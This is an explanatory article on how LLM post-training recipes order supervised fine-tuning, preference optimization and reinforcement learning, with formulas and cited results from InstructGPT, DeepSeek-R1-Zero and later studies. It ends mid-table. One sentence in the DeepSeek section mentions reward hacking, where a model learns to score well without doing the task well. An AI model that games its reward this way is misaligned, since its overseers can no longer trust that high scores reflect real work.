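# How published post-training recipes order supervised, preference and reinforcement stages

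## The training methods and the meaning of stage order

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to answer people. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. All such further training is called post-training. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) likewise describes pretraining as supplying general knowledge and capabilities, and post-training as adapting them to particular tasks and requirements.

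Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses. Preference methods train it on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and receives rewards for them. Developers usually combine several of these post-training methods, and their published recipes order them differently. A stage is one training run with one method, and a round is a sequence of stages that developers repeat with new data.

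### One prompt through the methods

Given the prompt "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost?", a base model might answer the question, or it might equally write a second exercise about pencils, because exercises often follow one another on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

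Every method below changes the same quantity, the probability that the model gives to a response. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it as a product over tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, a stage that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely.

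For SFT, somebody supplies a response: "Twelve pens are four lots of three, so they cost £8." The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The SFT loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each token of the supplied response. It falls as the model gives those tokens more probability. It has no term for bad responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts SFT, preference optimization and RL into one formula, in which a coefficient on each token determines how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token. The other methods mostly differ in how they set the coefficient and where the responses come from.

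Preference data adds the missing contrast. Suppose a rater sees two responses to the pen question, the worked one above and one that multiplies twelve by two and gives £24. The rater marks the worked response as better. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a single score. Its loss, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, is

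$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with weights $\phi$, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the worked response scores 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the worked response is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in scores determines the probability of a preference.

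Raters can also rank more than two responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank four to nine, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

In RL nobody supplies the response. The model samples one, and the reward model scores it. The usual objective subtracts a cost for drifting away from an earlier model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

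The average is now over prompts and the responses that the model itself samples. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the model that SFT produced. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the current model's output distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average, over sampled responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. If the pen answer scores 1.2 and is now twice as likely as under the reference, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 times log 2, about 0.07, which leaves 1.13. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and without the penalty the model being trained may collapse onto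 a few high-scoring answers.

### From the objective to an algorithm

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches that objective without any sampling during training and without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by a normalizing sum over all possible responses to the prompt. That sum is too expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, and expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of model to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so when this expression replaces the scores in the reward-model loss, the awkward term cancels. What is left is

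$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the preferred response's log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response.

Suppose the reference model gives the worked pen answer a log-probability of −20 and the wrong answer −19. If training starts from the reference model, both differences are initially 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, even though the wrong answer is more likely. Some steps later, the values are −18 and −20. The worked answer has gained 2 and the wrong one has lost 1, so the margin is 3 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.55. The loss would also be 0.55 if the worked answer had lost 1 and the wrong one had lost 4. DPO therefore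 controls the gap between the two responses, not the absolute probability of the better one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works on the RL objective directly. It also trains a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from a partly written response. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that estimate, and PPO makes the response's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO also calculates the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the response was sampled. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping this ratio to a narrow band removes the incentive to change the probability further based on one batch, an incentive that would otherwise lead to excessively large updates. A common band is 0.8 to 1.2.

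Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If one of four answers to the pen question is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25, the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. GRPO saves considerable memory by omitting PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because a response's advantage depends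 entirely on the other responses in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the source of the reward but doesn't specify the RL algorithm. For the pen question, a program extracts the final number and compares it with 8. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, replaces $r_\phi$ in the objective above with a reward that is a constant $\alpha$ if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and keeps the KL penalty. RLVR needs tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer, a program that must pass tests, or an instruction with a countable constraint. A letter of condolence has no such result, so a reward model or a human judge has to score it.

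Rejection sampling sits between SFT and RL. The model writes several responses, a reward model or a checker picks the best or the correct ones, and the model then trains only on those, with the ordinary SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rejection sampling from the current model did better than sampling from the model as it was at the start of the stage. The gap opened late in training, when the two models had diverged. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, did better than both.

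### Three things that "order" can mean

The arrows in a flow chart from SFT to DPO to RL can stand for at least three relations, and the same recipe can have a different stage order under each.

Stage order can refer to the starting checkpoint, the data source or the reference model. The starting checkpoint is the saved set of weights a stage loads before it begins. The data source is the model or person that wrote the responses used in the stage. The reference model is the one that a KL penalty or DPO loss keeps the new model close to. In the simplest case, all three are the same model. In the standard DPO procedure, Rafailov and colleagues sample pairs from the SFT model, start training from it and use it as the reference. When the model behind a public preference dataset is unavailable, they build a substitute reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

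| Method | Material for training | Usual source of the responses | Usual reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Single responses | People or another model | None |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples | The model at the start of the stage | None |
| DPO | Pairs of responses | The model at the start of the stage, or other models | The model at the start of the stage |
| PPO and GRPO | Responses with rewards | The model in training | The model at the start of the stage |

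Training is on-policy when the model learns from responses it has just sampled, and off-policy when the responses come from people, another model or an older version of itself. PPO and GRPO are on-policy in their usual form, and so is on-policy distillation, which uses a teacher's token probabilities instead of a reward. Zhao and colleagues separate the on-policy/off-policy distinction from the one between offline and online RL, which concerns whether training uses a fixed dataset or keeps interacting with an environment.

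In practice, "on-policy" often has a looser meaning. *Tulu 3* applies it to preference pairs that include a response from the SFT model that DPO will train. Strictly, those responses are on-policy only for the first update, because each update changes the model. The looser distinction still has some use, because in the *Tulu 3* experiments, DPO data that included such responses gave better average results than data from other models alone.

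The difference between a starting checkpoint and a data source is easiest to see when a recipe has two rounds. Suppose developers fine-tune a base model on 10,000 human-written answers, then apply RL to produce model A. They give model A 10,000 new prompts, have it answer each one several times and keep the answers that pass a check. They then run SFT again on the kept answers, starting from either model A or the base model.

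Both versions repeat the data collection, so a diagram of either would show a loop, but the weights have different histories. In the continued version, the new model inherits everything that the earlier training did to model A, including damage nobody has noticed. In the restarted version, model A influences its successor only through the text of the kept answers. Skill at questions like the one about pens will carry over if the prompts include such questions, but a habit that none of the 10,000 prompts brings out will not. Ouyang and colleagues write that fresh comparisons from the current best model can be used to train a new reward model "and then a new policy" (policy is the RL word for the model in training), which fits either version.

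If two consecutive RL stages both keep the SFT model as the reference, the later one is penalized for its whole distance from that model. If the reference is instead updated to the latest checkpoint, the later stage is penalized only for its own movement, and the penalty no longer covers the total drift from the SFT model. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* updates the reference at the start of every iteration. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of several consecutive DPO stages, also updates the reference in training, but it measures the results of all stages against one fixed model so that the numbers are comparable.

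### Why the order can change the result

The order of training stages matters partly because they all update the same weights, so a later stage can overwrite what an earlier one taught. *DeepSeekMath* describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The code stage raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 12.2% to 25.0%, and the mathematics stage lowered it to 12.2% again. The mathematics stage also lowered its score on MBPP, another coding benchmark, from 40.0% to 17.0%. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave 29.3% on HumanEval and 39.4% on MBPP. This was continued pretraining of a small model, with far more data than post-training uses, so losses in post-training may not be as large.

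The mechanism does not depend on pretraining, though. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) analyses DPO followed by SFT. Each phase moves the weights towards the optimum of its own loss without accounting for the other loss, so the model ends up outside the region where both are low.

Training methods also differ in how well they preserve a model's earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT and RL at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The paper explains that a task has many solutions, and on-policy RL tends towards those closest to the starting model, whereas SFT follows its examples even when they are far from it. That would make SFT riskier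 than RL as a late stage. Consistent with this, *SRFT* (2025) ran the two methods in both orders and found that SFT after RL gave weaker results on all its benchmarks.

The other reason is that RL can only reward responses the model actually produces, and the preceding stages determine which ones those are. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 tries and GRPO samples 16 responses. If the samples are independent, the chance that all of them fail is $(1 - p)^K$, where $p$ is the success rate and $K$ the number of samples. Here that is 98.4%, so the group contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. Otherwise every reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only remaining gradient then comes from the KL penalty. Sampling more responses would help, but a 50% chance of at least one success takes 693 samples.

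If an SFT stage raises the success rate to one in ten, all 16 samples fail only 18.5% of the time, as *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates for the same group size. At a success rate of three in ten, they all fail 0.33% of the time. A modest amount of imitation can therefore let RL learn from a problem that it could not learn from before.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group in which every answer is correct provides no learning signal, just like a group in which every answer is wrong. *Learning on the Job* (2025) derives that the signal is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. A prompt that suits one checkpoint may therefore be useless for the next. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since learning can stop while the other measurements still look healthy.

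Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond the answers it already samples. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL made the majority answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that RL promoted answers the model could already produce, and suggests that this may be partly due to its set-up, which reused the questions from SFT and a simple sampling method. Zhao and colleagues accept that RL with stronger guidance can lead a model to reasoning paths it would be unlikely to find by itself.

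A model's success rate before RL is not enough to judge how well SFT has prepared it for RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models from stronger SFT checkpoints can finish significantly below models from weaker ones after identical RL. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT examples, which other models or people wrote, and the model's own outputs, which RL trains on. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found a related effect when SFT ran for longer. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem peaked early and then declined, while scores on familiar ones kept rising. When SFT had run too long, RL could not recover the loss.

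## Whether to begin with supervised fine-tuning

Most published recipes put SFT first. The convention goes back to InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 in 2022. Nearly every later step in that recipe used SFT models in some way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went from base model to RL with no SFT. The two recipes get their rewards from different sources, which accounts for much of the difference in what they needed before RL.

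### InstructGPT step by step

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For the SFT stage, the labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For the reward model, the labellers ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The PPO stage needed no labels. It used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers of OpenAI's API, and ran for 256,000 episodes of one prompt and one response each, so each prompt was used about eight times on average.

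For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 60 for the RL stage and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day.) Labellers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to the model with SFT alone about 73% of the time.

The later steps depended on SFT models in several ways, including for their prompts. Customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so labellers wrote the initial prompts and the team trained early models on demonstrations alone. Requests that customers then typed into those models make up most of the final prompt set.

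The outputs that labellers ranked also came mostly from SFT models, with some from PPO models. A base model would have given the labellers less to choose between. When the team asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it returned three more writing assignments, and ranking outputs like these would reveal little about what makes a good story.

PPO then started from an SFT model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Since the reward model had learned mainly from SFT outputs, the penalty kept PPO near text that the reward model could score reliably. Human ratings were best when the penalty's weight was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

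According to the paper's main text, the reward model also started from the SFT model's weights, with a new output layer that returned a single number. But according to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public question-answering and language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model gave similar results, so the order of the stages did not depend on building the reward model from the SFT model.

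### Which SFT checkpoint

The team trained its SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Validation loss, the loss on held-out demonstrations, began to rise after the first epoch, which usually indicates overfitting. But reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more epochs, so the team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score. Validation loss probably rose because it measures the probability the model assigns to a labeller's exact words. A model that assigns more probability to its own phrasing does worse by that measure even if its answers get better.

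This choice also means that the three steps were not strictly consecutive. The team needed a reward model to choose its final SFT model, but most of the outputs used to train reward models came from SFT models.

For RL, Ouyang and colleagues trained separate models instead of starting PPO from the 16-epoch model. They used only two epochs of SFT and mixed in 10% pretraining data, because they found that this helped PPO. The same models served as the reference for the KL penalty. The appendix compares starting points with one and two epochs of SFT and with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mix stood out, and the paper reports that PPO did not seem very sensitive to these choices.

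Every starting point in that comparison had received some SFT. The closest the paper comes to removing SFT is an experiment that used GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the KL reference, but PPO still started from an SFT checkpoint. InstructGPT therefore shows that RL after SFT beats SFT alone, but not how PPO would perform if it started directly from GPT-3.

### PPO-ptx and the lost benchmark scores

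Plain PPO made the model more pleasing to labellers and worse at several standard language tasks. The paper calls this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, the team added a pretraining term to the RL objective and called the method PPO-ptx:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

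The left-hand part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. In the added part, $z$ is text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the term rises when the model assigns that text a higher probability. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8 and $\beta$ was 0.02. The team used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models unless otherwise specified.

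The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, prompted with a few worked examples. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
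| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and most of it on DROP and translation. It did less well without them. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so most of the decline was already present after SFT alone. The difference between the SFT and PPO scores does not isolate the effect of RL, because PPO started from a model fine-tuned for two epochs, while the SFT scores are for one fine-tuned for 16.

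A stronger KL penalty did not substitute for the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty's weight to 2.0, a hundred times the default, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. The benchmark losses remained and the reward fell sharply. The KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers many kinds of text, including some that resembles the benchmarks. Recipe designers can therefore protect earlier abilities by keeping some of the earlier data in a later stage, without reordering the stages.

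### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek wanted to learn whether reasoning could develop without demonstrations. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes the company's explanation that its earlier RL work had "heavily depended on supervised data, which are time-intensive to gather". Its R1-Zero experiment applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

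The reward had two parts, both calculated by rules. An accuracy reward checked the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between tags. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that large-scale RL could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

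*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer among many samples at test time, with no further training, raised the score to 86.7%. These figures are from January 2025; a version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, appeared in *Nature* later that year. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a score of 39.2% on the same test for DeepSeek-V3, the general assistant built on the same base model. The comparison isn't controlled, because DeepSeek trained V3 for much more than competition mathematics, but it does show that R1-Zero could reach a high score without SFT.

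The model's responses also became longer during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". The same paper notes that the source of the problems used in training is unknown, so outsiders cannot judge how closely they resembled the test problems.

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages. Its reward checked the final answer and the tags, so a correct solution that mixed English and Chinese earned as much as a clear one. A later reward for keeping to one language made the output more readable but lowered benchmark scores somewhat. Unlike R1-Zero, the full DeepSeek-R1 begins with a cold start, a small SFT stage before RL, as does Alibaba's Qwen3.

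*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes R1-Zero's training template, which contained instructions to reason first and then answer. The template did some of what SFT usually does, by getting the base model to respond to questions in a form that a program can check. Prompting had also helped GPT-3. Labellers liked its outputs much better when worked examples preceded the request, though still less than those of the SFT model.

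DeepSeek's result extends beyond one very large model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied RL directly to a diverse set of open base models and reports significant gains in accuracy and response length. It also found that starting from models with conventional SFT may limit the development of advanced reasoning behaviour. However, the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which random and incorrect rewards did about as well as correct ones for models such as Qwen2.5-Math. Part of the gain in such models must come from abilities acquired in pretraining, so a successful run without SFT may not carry over to a base model from another family.

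### What a checkable reward makes unnecessary

The table compares what InstructGPT took from SFT with what a recipe needs when a program computes the reward.

| What SFT supplied | Use in InstructGPT | With a checkable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Customers wrote most of them for early SFT models | Existing problems with known answers or tests |
| Outputs to compare | Labellers ranked them to train the reward model | Not needed |
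| Weights for the reward model | One possible start among several | Not needed |
| Reference for the KL penalty | Kept responses where the reward model was accurate | The base model, or no penalty |
| Starting point for RL | Gave PPO usable answers from the first step | Still needed, though a base model may be good enough |
| Style and readability | Demonstrations and rankings both taught them | Missing unless another reward or stage adds them |

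When a program checks the final answer, training doesn't need a reward model or the prompts and comparisons used to train one. The case for a KL penalty is also weaker, because the check works equally well however far the policy has moved. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed the KL term from GRPO, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) set its weight to zero. Checks can still be faulty. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found false rewards more common in programming than in mathematics, because incorrect tests reject good programs and overly simple ones pass bad programs.

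The base model's initial ability still limits RL, because RL learns only from answers the model samples. DeepSeek-V3-Base was correct on 15.6% of its AIME attempts before RL. If every problem had that success rate, only about 7% of 16-sample groups would contain no correct answer. Problems vary in difficulty, so the true share would be higher, but the model clearly produced some correct answers to reinforce. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or cannot produce enough successful samples on its own.

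Answer format can be an obstacle too. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task, and then changed the rules or appearance of the tasks. RL models handled the changes better, while SFT models tended to memorize the training rules. But the RL runs came after SFT, and the paper concludes that SFT was still necessary to stabilize the output format so that RL could achieve its gains. The study compares more SFT with a switch to RL, so it does not show that RL works better without any SFT, though people sometimes cite its title as an argument against SFT.

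SFT is optional before RL on checkable tasks if the base model already solves some of the problems and follows a template. For an assistant whose quality only people or a learned model can judge, the reasons for starting with SFT in InstructGPT still apply, except for supplying the reward model's starting weights. SFT costs little compared with RL, so few developers have a financial reason to skip it, and the more practical question is how much to do and on what data.

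### When a stronger SFT model stays ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia built seven SFT datasets of math and programming problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each dataset, and every increase in size improved the results. Their regression suggests that new prompts helped more than further answers to the same prompts, although it fits three coefficients to only seven points.

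Repeating the data also helped at this stage. Scores rose until about the fifth epoch and levelled off by the sixth, much as InstructGPT's SFT models had kept improving after their validation loss began to rise. The paper suggests exposure bias as the reason. In SFT the model always continues correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and more of these can accumulate over a long solution.

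The team then ran the same mathematics RL from three SFT models: two trained on its fifth and seventh datasets, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained from the same base model on R1's outputs. The stronger starting model stayed ahead, but its AIME 2024 lead over the fifth-dataset model shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6. The remaining lead may be partly noise, since the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a score averaged over 64 samples per problem, which implies about 1.0 for the difference between two such scores.

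A second comparison is between the finished models AceReason-Nemotron 1.0 and 1.1, which the paper describes as having the same RL recipe. Version 1.0 started from DeepSeek's distilled model, and version 1.1 started from Nvidia's own SFT model.

| Benchmark | Version 1.0, before and after RL | Version 1.1, before and after RL | Lead of 1.1 before RL | Lead of 1.1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 → 69.0 | 62.0 → 72.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
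| AIME 2025 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 37.6 → 51.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 34.1 → 44.1 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

The lead shrank on three of the four tests and grew on AIME 2025. RL therefore made up for part of a weaker SFT stage, but the amount varied considerably between tests. The study has no run that starts RL from the base model, so it does not show whether the SFT stage was worth having at all.

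### When a higher SFT score misleads

Kang and colleagues tested more widely how scores after SFT relate to scores after RL, in experiments that took over a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on varying amounts and selections of reasoning examples, applied GRPO to each resulting model and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The two scores were only loosely correlated. In a linear fit for the Llama models, the SFT score accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final score.

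Repetition was one cause of the mismatch. Training for eight epochs instead of two on the same examples took four times the computation and gave a better score after SFT, but a visibly worse model after RL. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama trained on more varied data without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than Llama trained on repeated data, but 5.94% higher after RL. Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

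The score after SFT was also misleading for short examples. They resemble what the model would have written anyway, so it learns them quickly and its score rises early. But models trained on the shortest solutions then gained much less from RL than models trained on a random selection, so a team that picked its SFT data by the score after SFT would have picked the wrong set.

Qwen3 provides the most direct test of leaving SFT out, because the Llama and Mistral models were already instruction-tuned. SFT raised Qwen3's scores substantially, but in several settings SFT followed by RL produced no better a model than RL applied directly to the base model, and in some it produced a clearly worse one. But SFT on the longest examples, or on 10,000 of the longest together with 10,000 of the shortest, led to the best final Qwen3 models in the study. The benefit of SFT before RL depended on the choice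 of examples, and scores after SFT did not predict which examples would lead to the best model after RL.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of repeating SFT data. It compares copies of EvoLM-4B that were fine-tuned for either 2 or 32 epochs on the same mathematics examples and then trained with identical GRPO. EvoLM-4B's developers had kept test problems out of its pretraining data. The study also tests DFT, an SFT loss that weights each token by its probability, and a repair of the 32-epoch model. Each score below is the mean of two averages, one over five mathematics benchmarks and one over three tests of other subjects.

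| Starting point for RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT for 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| SFT for 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| DFT | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| SFT for 32 epochs, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model that scored best before RL finished last, while the one that scored worst finished first. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that the model became hard for RL to change. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32. The 32-epoch model was almost certain of nearly every token, so its samples differed little and GRPO had little to learn from.

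The repair supports this explanation. It averages the weights of the 32-epoch model and the base model, then restores the base values of the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. This undoes much of what SFT taught, which explains the score of 5.4, but it also makes the model easier to change. Averaging alone raised the result after RL to 17.0. The reset added another half-point, which is too small a gain to say much about its effect, particularly as the results come without error margins.

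Thirty-two epochs is an extreme amount of training, and the same study found a less consistent pattern on a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks that require tools, the model with longer SFT ended up with a lower score on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but a higher one on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1). The paper's text describes it as worse on both, which is inconsistent with the paper's own scores.

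### Reconciling the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the Nvidia study, the stronger SFT model did better because it was trained on more problems and more solutions to each. Where a higher score was misleading, it came from repeating the same examples or choosing easy ones. New problems and solutions can widen the range of questions that a model sometimes gets right, which gives RL more correct answers to reinforce, whereas heavy repetition mainly raises the probability of answers the model already gives. This explanation fits the published results, but nobody has varied the amount of new data and the amount of repetition separately under the same long RL recipe.

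RL settings also affect the results. Liu, Yang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. After their second RL stage, a temperature of 0.6 gave 64.6% on AIME 2024, 0.85 gave 67.6% and 1.0 gave 65.3%. That three-point range is larger than the 1.6-point gap between two of their SFT models after RL. They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. Kang and colleagues sampled at 1.0 throughout and limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, whereas the Nvidia team raised the limit in steps to 32,000. A model that seems unsuited to RL under one configuration might do better under another.

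The evidence still favours stopping SFT earlier when RL will follow. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that several epochs help when SFT is the final stage, but that earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for RL. Meta gave a similar reason for keeping SFT light in Llama 4. Earlier, the InstructGPT team had trained the SFT model that people would judge for 16 epochs and the one that went on to PPO for two. However, the team compared only one and two epochs for the PPO starting point.

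### Choosing a checkpoint before running RL

The direct way to choose is to run RL from every candidate, but a single RL run took Kang and colleagues up to five days on eight GPUs. They found two predictors that needed less compute. One, the loss on held-out SFT examples, predicted how much RL would still add. When this loss rose steeply with repeated epochs, the later gain from RL was small. InstructGPT's team had found the same loss a poor guide to how people would rate an SFT model.

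The other predictor is Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@5 is 78%. To see why this helps, suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first model has the better Pass@1, at 50% against 40%, but its Pass@64 is also 50%, while the second model's is nearly 100%. RL can reinforce the second model's correct answers on every problem, but the first model produces no correct answers to reinforce on half of them.

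Kang and colleagues compared how well each measure predicted the ranking of models after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
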